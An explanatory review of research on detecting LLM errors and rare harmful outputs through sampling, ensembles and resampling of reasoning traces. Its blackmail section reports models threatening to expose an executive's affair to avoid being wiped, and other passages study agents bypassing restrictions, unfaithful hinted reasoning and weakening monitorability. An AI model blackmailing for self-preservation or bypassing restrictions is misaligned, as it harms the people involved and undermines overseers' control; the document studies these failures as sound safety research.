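An answer that is wrong every time is the worst case for any method based on spread. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's greedy answer to a factual question was wrong and 15 more samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all meant the same thing. Which errors count depends on these settings, because some would no longer be unanimous at a higher temperature.

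For one Llama model's answers to science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC on self-consistent errors never exceeded 0.54. This follows almost entirely from the definition, since semantic entropy detects errors by the disagreement between samples, and self-consistent errors are chosen for having none.

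Across nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. So as a model improves, a larger share of its remaining mistakes may be ones that agreement can't detect. Methods that don't use repeated samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. A small network trained to recognise errors from the Llama model's internal activity scored 0.92 on varying errors but 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

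In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which all samples had the same meaning, and found that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. They tried to separate the right answers from the wrong ones using the logits, whose overall size may indicate how much relevant training the model has had. Probabilities don't reflect that size, because they stay the same when the same number is added to every logit. On unanimous answers, the logits gave AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67, which is a weak signal but better than semantic entropy, which scores 0.5 by construction.

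Samples can all give the same wrong answer without any hidden link between them if the model strongly favours that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this explanation on Ding's data. For each set of samples with a wrong majority, they used the other sets for the same question to estimate how strongly the model favoured each wrong answer, then simulated independent draws with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the measured agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In their own experiment, with five open-weight models and a fixed procedure, it reproduced practically all of the agreement.

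The gap in Ding's data probably comes from the participants' different prompts. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of differences between the models, but a simulation that let the preferences vary from run to run more than closed the gap on AIME. The result for the fixed procedure is expected, because separate samples from one prompt at fixed settings are independent draws. A model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 will produce about 45 copies of it in 50 samples. Drawing 500 samples would measure that probability more precisely but add no evidence that the answer is true. The simulation doesn't explain why the model prefers the wrong answer.

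### Why reasoning can narrow the errors

Models that write a reasoning trace before answering are right more often, but their wrong answers are also more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this in two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a trace, using the same weights. For a question with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the probability that two wrong samples match is:

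collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If four of six wrong samples give the same answer, and the other two differ from it and from each other, the collision index is 12/30, or 0.4.

Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks, using two model sizes. The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. On GPQA it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where each mode produced at least two errors. Nine comparisons had enough such problems, and the index rose in all nine.

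Reasoning can raise the index without leading more samples to the same wrong answer. Suppose that without reasoning all eight samples are wrong, four because of the same misreading and four because of different arithmetic slips. The index is 12/56, or 0.21. If reasoning corrects the slips, only the four identical wrong samples remain, and the index rises to 1 even though the misreading is no more common than before. Restricting the comparison to problems that both modes get wrong doesn't exclude this explanation.

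The practical harm in Althoubi's tests was small. Fewer than half the samples were right on 14% of problems with reasoning, compared with 37% without it, so a vote could go wrong on fewer problems. Agreement also remained informative. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model's agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without it. On the other four benchmarks, the figures were 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without it.

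Both modes used the same weights, so this experiment measures the effect of writing a trace, not of training a model to reason. Such training could narrow the distribution further. In a common method, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Suppose a model uses approach A on 60% of attempts and approach B on 40%, and A succeeds on 90% of the training problems and B on 80%. Training keeps shifting probability towards A, because A is correct more often and the model gets no reward for keeping B as an alternative. On a new problem where A fails and B works, nearly all samples now give A's wrong answer, whereas about 60% would have before training.

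Direct evidence for this is still limited. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues, which found that this kind of training greatly reduced the variety of ways a model continued its reasoning. That study kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so it doesn't show what happens to reasoning that ends in a wrong one.

### Ensembles of separately trained models

All samples from one model come from the same weights, so they share any mistake the weights contain. Models trained separately can make different mistakes, so comparing their answers is more like comparing forecasts from several weather centres than comparing repeated runs of one centre's model.

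Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, worked out how much error such an ensemble can reveal. They measure error by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. Part of the loss, E, is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest splits exactly into two terms:

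average loss of the models − E = (average loss − loss of the combined prediction) + (loss of the combined prediction − E)

The first bracketed term is the spread, which reflects how far the models disagree. The second is the error that remains after combining them, and disagreement doesn't reveal it.

Suppose E is zero and two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the correct token. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.916, which average 0.511. The averaged probability, 0.65, has a loss of 0.431, so disagreement accounts for 0.080, or about 16%, of the average loss. If both models had assigned 0.4, they would have agreed perfectly, but their average loss would have been higher, at 0.916. For the same reason, comparing the forecasts in a weather ensemble does not reveal a bias they all share.

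Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in several families of open-weight models and in small models they trained themselves. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the spread by about 5–13%. The error that the models shared fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing fraction of the total. The size of that fraction depends on the estimate of E, which nobody knows exactly. Among the larger public models, disagreement was also a better guide than a single model's entropy to where that model's predictions were poor, as judged by a stronger model. These results concern next-token prediction and may not carry over to whole answers or to an agent's actions.

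Building an ensemble takes less compute if one model is trained part of the way and then continued several times with the remaining data in different orders, but this removes much of the disagreement. According to the fitted formula, models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread that fully separate training would give, and models that separate for only the last tenth lose about 82%. Such an ensemble can look confident merely because its members share so much training.

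Two studies of whether different companies' models repeat each other's mistakes report very different rates, but the rates aren't directly comparable. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors and found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them. That percentage is a share of all those questions, including the ones the Llama model got right. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 such questions in GPQA, or 67%. Some matches will happen by chance because GPQA offers only three wrong options per question, but Ding put the chance rate at 31%.

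A second model can therefore catch many repeated errors, but its agreement is not independent confirmation. The second model may also help simply because it knows more. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answers. With a much larger Llama model as the second model, the AUROC on one set of self-consistent errors rose from 0.825 to 0.874. A much larger model from the first model's own family reached 0.869, so most of that gain seems to come from size rather than the difference in family.

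### When the samples agree on harmful conduct

The judge provides the standard for evaluating conduct, as the correct answer does for facts, and entropy can't replace it. An agent that asks for permission in 99% of samples and bypasses the restriction in 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and so does an agent with those percentages reversed. An agent that bypasses the restriction every time has an entropy of zero, which counts as most trustworthy under semantic entropy. Unanimous harmful samples call for a warning, just as a forecaster issues one when all 50 ensemble members predict a storm.

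Farquhar and colleagues exclude this case from their method, noting that training with the wrong objectives can systematically produce dangerous behaviour. In a 2024 University of Oxford announcement, Farquhar said the most dangerous failures happen when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

Low spread makes it easier to choose what to explain. When nearly all samples for a prompt take the same course, one completion represents the distribution well, and explaining why the model took that course covers most of what it would do under that prompt. An investigator has to draw several samples to find out whether they agree.

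How much a model's answers vary also affects which remedies can work. Suppose a developer has an agent make each decision 11 times and carries out the majority choice. If 30% of samples are harmful, the vote lowers the rate of harmful actions to about 8%. If 80% are harmful, roughly as in the recreated security incident with Claude Mythos 5, the vote raises the rate to about 99%. To correct behaviour that consistent, the developer has to change the prompt, the agent's permissions or the model's training.

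## Finding where answers diverge by resampling

Even when we know that 1% of runs end in a bypass, we still have to find where those runs diverge from the others. In the permission example they diverge at the first token, but in a long answer the decision may come hundreds of tokens in or build up over many sentences. To locate it, researchers keep the first part of a completion, resample the rest many times, and repeat this from different cutoff points. Unlike a Gumbel-max replay, each continuation uses new random numbers, so the results describe what the model tends to do from that point on.

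### Tokens where the answer forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, cut at every token. They started from one completion, the base path. At each position t they listed the tokens GPT-3.5 might have written there, up to ten with a probability of at least 5%, and drew 30 continuations after each. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. The outcome distribution at position t is then:

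o(t) = Σ p(w) × o(t, w)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers among the continuations that follow w. Suppose the agent has written "The next step is to", and the next token is "contact" with probability 0.8 or "try" with probability 0.2. A bypass occurs in 5% of continuations after "contact" and 45% after "try". Before the draw, the probability of a bypass is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.13. If the program draws "try", the probability rises to 0.45.

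Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if swapping it for a probable alternative leads to very different outcomes. In one trivia question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 33rd token of its original response, resampled continuations most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. The original response then named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and from there almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer. The probability of the last token would suggest a confidence of nearly 100%, but confidence at the start of the same text was about 40%.

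Some forks occurred at tokens that look unimportant. In a word problem about electricity, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The correct answer, 21, was the most common at the start of the text but had disappeared before this fork.

To find forks automatically, the researchers measured how far each outcome distribution was from the first, and fitted a statistical model to detect sudden breaks in that series. Across seven tasks with 30 questions each, the share of questions with at least one break ranged from 0% for puzzles about coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. It was 43% for a multiple-choice exam and 7% for short stories.

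They also estimated how likely a text is to finish without the program drawing a token that would have changed the outcome substantially. If h(t) is the probability of drawing such a token at position t, the standard formula for this survival probability is:

S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

A 1% risk at each of 150 tokens leaves a survival probability of only 22%. The averages Bigelow and colleagues report for their seven tasks lie between 13% and 33%. Those averages come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so they may not hold for current models.

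The formula for o(t) implies that a token with probability p can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1/p, because otherwise the answers containing that token would alone exceed the outcome's total probability. A token that raises the probability of a bypass from 1% to nearly 100% must therefore have a probability of about 1% or less. Bigelow and colleagues ignored tokens below 5%, so their procedure would not have examined "override", which had a probability of 1%. Using the procedure to study rare behaviour, such as harmful answers, requires a much lower cutoff or a base path that already shows the behaviour.

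The formula as printed also weights each continuation by its probability. Probable continuations already turn up more often in random draws, so this counts their probability twice. Counting the answers without weights would be safer.

### Forks and sampling noise

Analysing one base path took about a million tokens, or $2 at the time, and the whole study cost about $500. Drawing fewer continuations saves money but makes real forks hard to recognise. *Forking Fast* (2026) finds that with many continuations, the outcome distribution is nearly flat or drifts slowly, except for sudden changes at a few forking points. With 20 continuations at every second token, a reader can't tell these changes from noise in the paper's plots.

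If an answer has a probability of 0.5 at every position and each position gets 20 continuations, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Among 100 such pairs, chance alone will produce about one jump of 40 points or more. The largest jump in a text may therefore be noise, and anyone who wants to explain it should first draw a fresh batch of continuations at that position.

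Later work suggests why small tokens can matter. The forks that *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) selects in competition mathematics problems are mostly at short symbols such as "=", "−" or a variable name, but 83% of them fall in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then forgot to count the host of the birthday party. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. A comma can commit the model to a kind of sentence that leaves out something the rest of the solution needs. The paper offers this case and two similar ones as illustrations, not as a test of what the token caused.

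Continuations from intermediate points may also help to correct an answer. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, split the reasoning of seven open-weight models at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and completed it once from each split. On two years of AIME problems, the most frequent answer among these completions was up to 13 percentage points more accurate than the original answer. Part of the gain may come from the extra length available to the completions. The researchers limited each call to 8,192 new tokens, so a completion from a late split had more room in total than the original solution, which may have run out of space on hard problems.

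### From tokens to sentences

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and most people who want an explanation think in steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples from the boundaries between sentences rather than from individual tokens. An older approach stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This fails when a necessary step always comes late in the trace, because every forced answer before that step is wrong and all the earlier sentences look equally useless. Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model continue normally after each sentence.

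Another difficulty is that the model may replace the removed sentence with one that means the same thing. If "I should check the units" becomes "Let me check the units", we can't tell from the comparison whether checking mattered. *Thought Anchors* therefore counts only the continuations that begin with a sentence that has a different meaning. In its mathematics problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including decisions to go back and start again, affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

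Resampling changes everything after the cut at once, so it doesn't show which earlier sentence led to which later one. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this criticism and also objects to the amount of computation resampling takes. Its own method, which suits explaining a single trace, keeps the written text, hides parts of it and estimates how much each part contributed to a given later step. Resampling is better suited to finding out what else could have happened.

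### Importance and resilience

Macar and Bogdan developed the sentence method further in *Thought Branches*, the 2025 paper that argues against explaining a reasoning model from a single trace. Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all outcomes a and is zero if the two distributions are the same. For a sentence S, the researchers take P from continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning replaces S, and Q from continuations that keep S.

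Suppose the agent's trace contains the sentence "The backup account still has write access". With invented figures, the outcomes are:

| Continuations | Stops and asks | Looks for a permitted route | Bypasses the restriction | Divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence stays | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A different sentence replaces it | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| The idea also never returns | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

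The importance of the sentence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. The measure is never negative, so a sentence that lowered the rate of bypasses could get the same score as one that raised it.

The figure of 0.12 understates the idea's effect, because the agent may think of the backup account again later. In the example, this happens in 31% of the continuations, and those end in a bypass as often as continuations of the unchanged trace. Macar and colleagues therefore also calculate importance from only the continuations in which the idea never returns. They call this counterfactual++ importance, and it is 0.32 in the last row of the table.

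Resilience measures how persistently an idea comes back after it is removed. The program removes a sentence, draws a new continuation and searches it for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is similar enough, the program cuts the text at that point and draws again. The resilience score is the number of rounds before a continuation contains no similar sentence.

Keeping only the continuations without the idea creates a selection problem. Suppose 10% of the agent's continuations end in a bypass for some other reason, and the agent always mentions the backup account first. Discarding every continuation that mentions the account would remove all the bypasses, so the sentence would look decisive even though it had changed nothing. A high score on the stricter measure can therefore mean either that an idea causes the outcome or only that it accompanies it.

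Both measures also depend on the test for whether two sentences differ in meaning. Macar and colleagues turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together, and count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median. Half the cases always fall below a median, so even if nearly all the replacements for a sentence meant the same thing, the less similar half would count as different and the measured effect would be too small.

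### Why the models chose blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a fictional scenario that Anthropic researchers designed. An AI system called Alex handles email for a consulting firm. It reads that the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 pm, and that Johnson is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe. Their traces often contain lines such as "My primary goal is survival", so a reader may conclude that a wish to survive caused the blackmail.

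The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and drew 100 continuations for every sentence. If each trace has 50 sentences, that is 400,000 continuations in total. A judge model sorted the responses into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and another program labelled each sentence by its function in the trace.

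The simple importance score was about the same for every kind of sentence, but the stricter measure showed differences. Sentences about self-preservation scored between about 0.001 and 0.003, while sentences containing plans, such as a decision to email Johnson about the affair, scored higher. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after one to four rounds. Inserting extra sentences about survival hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The researchers concluded that such statements look more like justifications after the fact than causes.

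If two outcomes are about equally common, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. The self-preservation group's low score is more convincing because the group included any sentence that combined a plan with a concern for survival, which should have raised its score.

Sampling noise makes the divergence scores less convincing. Even if a sentence had no effect, comparing 100 continuations with another 100 would give an average divergence of about 0.01 when two outcomes are common. Scores well below that suggest that the researchers pooled many continuations or that most continuations ended the same way whatever sentence came first. In the second case, few sentences of any kind could have changed the outcome, so a low score for one kind is weak evidence about that kind's effect.

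The result for plans is also less surprising than it seems. A sentence in which the model decides to threaten Johnson almost describes the blackmail, so continuations that never include such a sentence will contain less of it.

The researchers started from traces that ended in blackmail, so they left out those in which a model wrote about its survival and then accepted the shutdown. Comparing the two groups could show whether thoughts about survival affect the outcome earlier in a trace, before the model has settled on an action. Twenty traces per model, all from one scenario, also can't support a general claim about what motivates these systems.

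Most importantly, deleting a sentence about survival leaves the threat itself in the prompt, which still includes the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could use this information in every forward pass without writing it down. Macar and colleagues accept that their finding is null and doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role. A more direct test would remove the planned wipe from the emails, leave the affair in, and compare the rates of blackmail.

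The experiment gives good reason to doubt explanations that quote a line about survival from a single trace and treat it as the cause. It also means that a monitor that reads traces to catch blackmail would probably work better if it looked for attention to someone's weak spot and plans to exploit it, rather than for declarations about survival.

### Edits the model could have written

If a sentence in a trace affects the model's behaviour, changing it might prevent harm. Earlier researchers often tested this by inserting their own sentence. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, because the model would probably not have written that sentence at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and choose one with the desired meaning.

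They tried both in the blackmail scenario and in a similar whistleblowing scenario, with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other models or from other traces by the same model had little effect on the final decision. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the harmful behaviour.

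In the blackmail traces, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the on-policy ones. A sentence that doesn't fit the trace may have no effect on the next steps, much as random noise faded in Hollingsworth's weather forecasts.

On mathematics problems, the pattern partly reversed. The model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences but 32.3% of the on-policy ones, though the on-policy sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on the reasoning that followed. So when a handwritten edit fails to prevent blackmail, that is poor evidence that the idea in it can't matter, but this caution may not apply to handwritten corrections in algebra.

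The comparison also doesn't show why on-policy sentences work better. Their advantage could come from being specific, since they tend to refer to what the model has just written, as in "However, that's speculative", whereas many of the handwritten ones would fit anywhere. High probability alone doesn't explain the difference, because when the researchers had an agent use token probabilities to compose more likely sentences, these still worked less well than resampled ones.

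On-policy edits can require many samples in the cases that matter most. If a model would express doubt at a certain point once in 1,000 draws, a researcher needs about 1,000 draws to get one such sentence. If the model would practically never express doubt there, the researcher will have no such sentence to use.

### Influences that build up gradually

A model's reasoning trace may leave out something that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues studied this by adding a misleading hint to exam questions, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. They asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the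 hint.

Macar and colleagues copied the first sentence of this trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider.

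A similar rise would occur even without a hint. The model becomes more likely to answer B as it receives more of any trace that ends in B, because the last sentences nearly state the answer. A fair comparison would use traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The word "Wait", which often marks reconsideration, provides better evidence. It appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider its reasoning.

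If influence can spread out like this, a strong influence can still give each sentence a low score. Suppose 20 sentences each raise the probability of the hinted answer by 2 percentage points, taking it from 20% to 60%. Around the middle of the trace, each sentence has an importance of only about 0.0008, less than the self-preservation sentences had in the blackmail study. Keeping an idea out of the rest of the trace only partly solves this, because earlier mentions remain and may already have had their effect.

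For a study of job applications, the researchers therefore looked for small effects across many traces. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The résumés stayed the same while the names suggested a Black or white man or woman. The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, drew one continuation at every sentence, and grouped sentences of similar meaning. The effect of a group is:

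effect = average of [P(yes after the sentence) − P(yes before the sentence)]

This measure can be positive or negative, and it separates sentences that affect a decision from those that only state it. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time, but its effect was tiny because the decision had already been made. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered that chance by 5.9 points.

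Small effects are harder to interpret. With one continuation per sentence, each difference being averaged is −1, 0 or 1, so an average over 5,000 sentences can still have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Macar and colleagues write that describing a candidate as overqualified made refusals more likely. Yet for four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that most increased the likelihood of an interview, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. Either the effect depends on the surrounding text or some of these figures are noise.

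Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often in traces about Black women than in traces about white men, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of particular sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups. This is weaker evidence than the effects measured by resampling, because a sentence that merely announces the decision can look like a cause in a regression. Still, researchers can detect the bias by comparing hundreds of traces, even if none of them mentions race or gender.

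### Whether hidden states contain the other branches

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks at unexpected tokens may mean that a model settles its final answer only as it writes, without planning it beforehand. If so, the model's internal activity before a fork might reflect how undecided the answer is. A researcher who could measure this directly from the activity would not need to sample a million tokens for every text.

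Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested the idea on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal numbers at a token to predict the outcome distribution that resampling gives at that token. They measured the error with the same divergence as Macar and colleagues. For comparison, they trained another probe on the internal numbers of a different model, Gemma, as it read the same text.

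| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma's activity | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's own activity | 0.11 |

Most of the information is apparently in the text, since Gemma's activity predicts the outcomes quite well. Llama's own activity predicts them better, perhaps because it contains traces of tendencies that the text doesn't yet show. But Gemma was the smaller model, at 2 billion parameters, so some of the difference could come from it processing the text less well.

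The errors look smaller than they would on new problems. Zur and colleagues had only ten examples, and they tested each probe on unseen tokens from the same kind of text it had learned from, where neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same outcome distribution. Both probes share this advantage, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either error alone.

In a second experiment, they tried to push the model towards a chosen answer by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. In one question, the model had to work out the profit on a book that cost 25.00 and sold for 25.75. Pushing it towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well until it wrote the word "loss", and hardly at all afterwards. Across positions in this text, the success of the push correlated (0.57) with the probability that the model would have given the correct answer without it.

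The measure used by Zur and colleagues supports the claim that it is easier to steer a model towards an answer that is still fairly probable. This is narrower than their conclusion that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain, because a model that was 95% sure of the correct answer would count as certain, yet that answer would be highly probable. The finding would still be useful for safety work if it holds in larger models, because an intervention would be more likely to work before the fork than after it.

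A successful probe also does not show that a model considers its alternatives as a person might, because information can help predict an outcome even if the model doesn't use it. To show that the model does use the information, researchers would have to change it and observe the predicted change in the outcomes.

### When less of the reasoning is visible

Sentence-level resampling works best when a model writes out the steps that its decision depends on, and newer models do this less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening, including their reliance on visible reasoning for hard problems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. OpenAI's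 *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links part of the change to better pretraining. Models that predict text more accurately also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and later training can make them better at controlling what that reasoning contains when they do write it out.

Resampling would still find forks in such models, because different outcomes from one prompt still come from different draws of tokens. If the agent bypasses the restriction in 1% of runs, the probability of a bypass must rise from 0.01 to 1 over the text of each of those runs. In a long written trace, the rise may take 50 sentences, and a reader can follow what happened at each. If the agent writes nothing before it acts, the whole rise may happen at one token, "override". Resampling would locate that token, but the reasons for its probability of 0.01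 would lie in the forward pass, and finding them would require studying the model's internal activity.

A company may also keep the trace hidden, so that outsiders can't cut it and resample from there. Nearly all resampling work so far has used open-weight models, which a researcher can make continue from any point. With agents, investigators can also cut the record of actions. Anthropic's reruns of the attack that one model broke off relied on a record that contained commands and their results as well as reasoning. Such reruns can compare what happens after each command even if the model explains none of them, as long as the investigator can restore the files and systems to their state at that moment.

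## Rare harmful answers and why single tests miss them

Resampling studies usually draw 100 or fewer continuations from each point, so a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost never appear. But if a model handles a billion requests a day and each carries that risk, it will give about 100,000 harmful answers a day.

### How many samples a rare event needs

If a behaviour has probability p in each sample, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore:

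P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a set of n = 10,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The expected number of harmful answers is n × p = 1, but this is an average across many such sets. About 37% of them contain none, 37% contain one and 26% contain two or more. A tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

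It is easy to confuse the expected number of harmful answers with the probability of getting at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly calculate an average of one harmful answer a day, but their formula also gives a probability of 1 that a harmful answer occurs on any given day. The correct probability is 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful answer.

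If all n answers are harmless, the rate of harmful answers may still be above zero, but the tester can put an upper limit on it. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which n harmless answers in a row would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Harmless answers, with no harmful ones | Upper 95% limit on the rate |
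|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method for samples that include some harmful answers. The same method gives the limits in the table for samples with none. For 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. The relative precision depends mainly on how many harmful answers the tester sees. The standard error is about 32% of the estimate with 10 harmful answers and about 10% with 100. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, seeing 100 harmful answers takes about a million samples.

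These intervals account only for chance in sampling, and for rare events the judge's mistakes can matter more. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, compared the labels that a judge model gave to word-for-word identical answers. The labels differed in 0.44% of pairs from one tested model and 3.61% from another. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, it will flag about ten of 10,000 harmless answers, as many as a perfect judge would flag if the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000. Someone has to read the flagged answers before treating the count as a rate of harm.

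### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues measured how much a single test can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any wording designed to defeat safety training. For each request, they took one greedy answer and drew 10,000 samples at temperature 1. They counted an answer as harmful if a judge model scored it 0.75 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

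| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so it doesn't measure how often answers are harmful. The comparison also changes both the decoding method, from greedy to sampling, and the number of answers, from one to 10,000. A single sample at temperature 1 would have been a fairer baseline for judging what the extra samples add.

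False alarms from the judge could explain some of these figures but probably not the largest ones. If false alarms were equally common on every request and explained the whole 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, their rate would be about 1 in 50,000. At the same rate, they would account for about 18% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, far below 74.0%. False alarms could explain the difference only if the judge made many more of them on Llama's answers.

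The number of samples can also change which of two models looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. To see how this can happen, suppose model A answers five requests harmfully half the time, model B answers 100 requests harmfully once in 1,000 times, and neither answers any other request harmfully. With one sample per request, A gives 2.5 harmful answers on average and B gives 0.1. After 10,000 samples per request, A has given harmful answers to five requests and B to about 100.

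The ranking from 10,000 samples, in which B is worse, is the right one if the concern is a determined user who can repeat any request thousands of times. If users ask each question once, A does 25 times as much harm as B. A safety comparison should therefore state how many attempts it allows.

All five models are small, so the percentages don't apply to today's leading models. The test also takes a lot of computation because it requires more than three million answers per model.

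### Information that a model was supposed to forget

Developers sometimes train a model to forget private data or copyrighted text, a process called unlearning, and they usually check the result with greedy decoding. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had worked, but its sampled answers still contained correct information. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%.

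The upper limit bounds the rate of correct answers rather than estimating it, and it depends on the number of samples. With 28 samples, the 95% limit would be just above 10% even if the model never answered correctly. With 1,024 samples, the number Scholten and colleagues used in other tests, the model would have to answer correctly in about 8.5% of them to reach the same limit.

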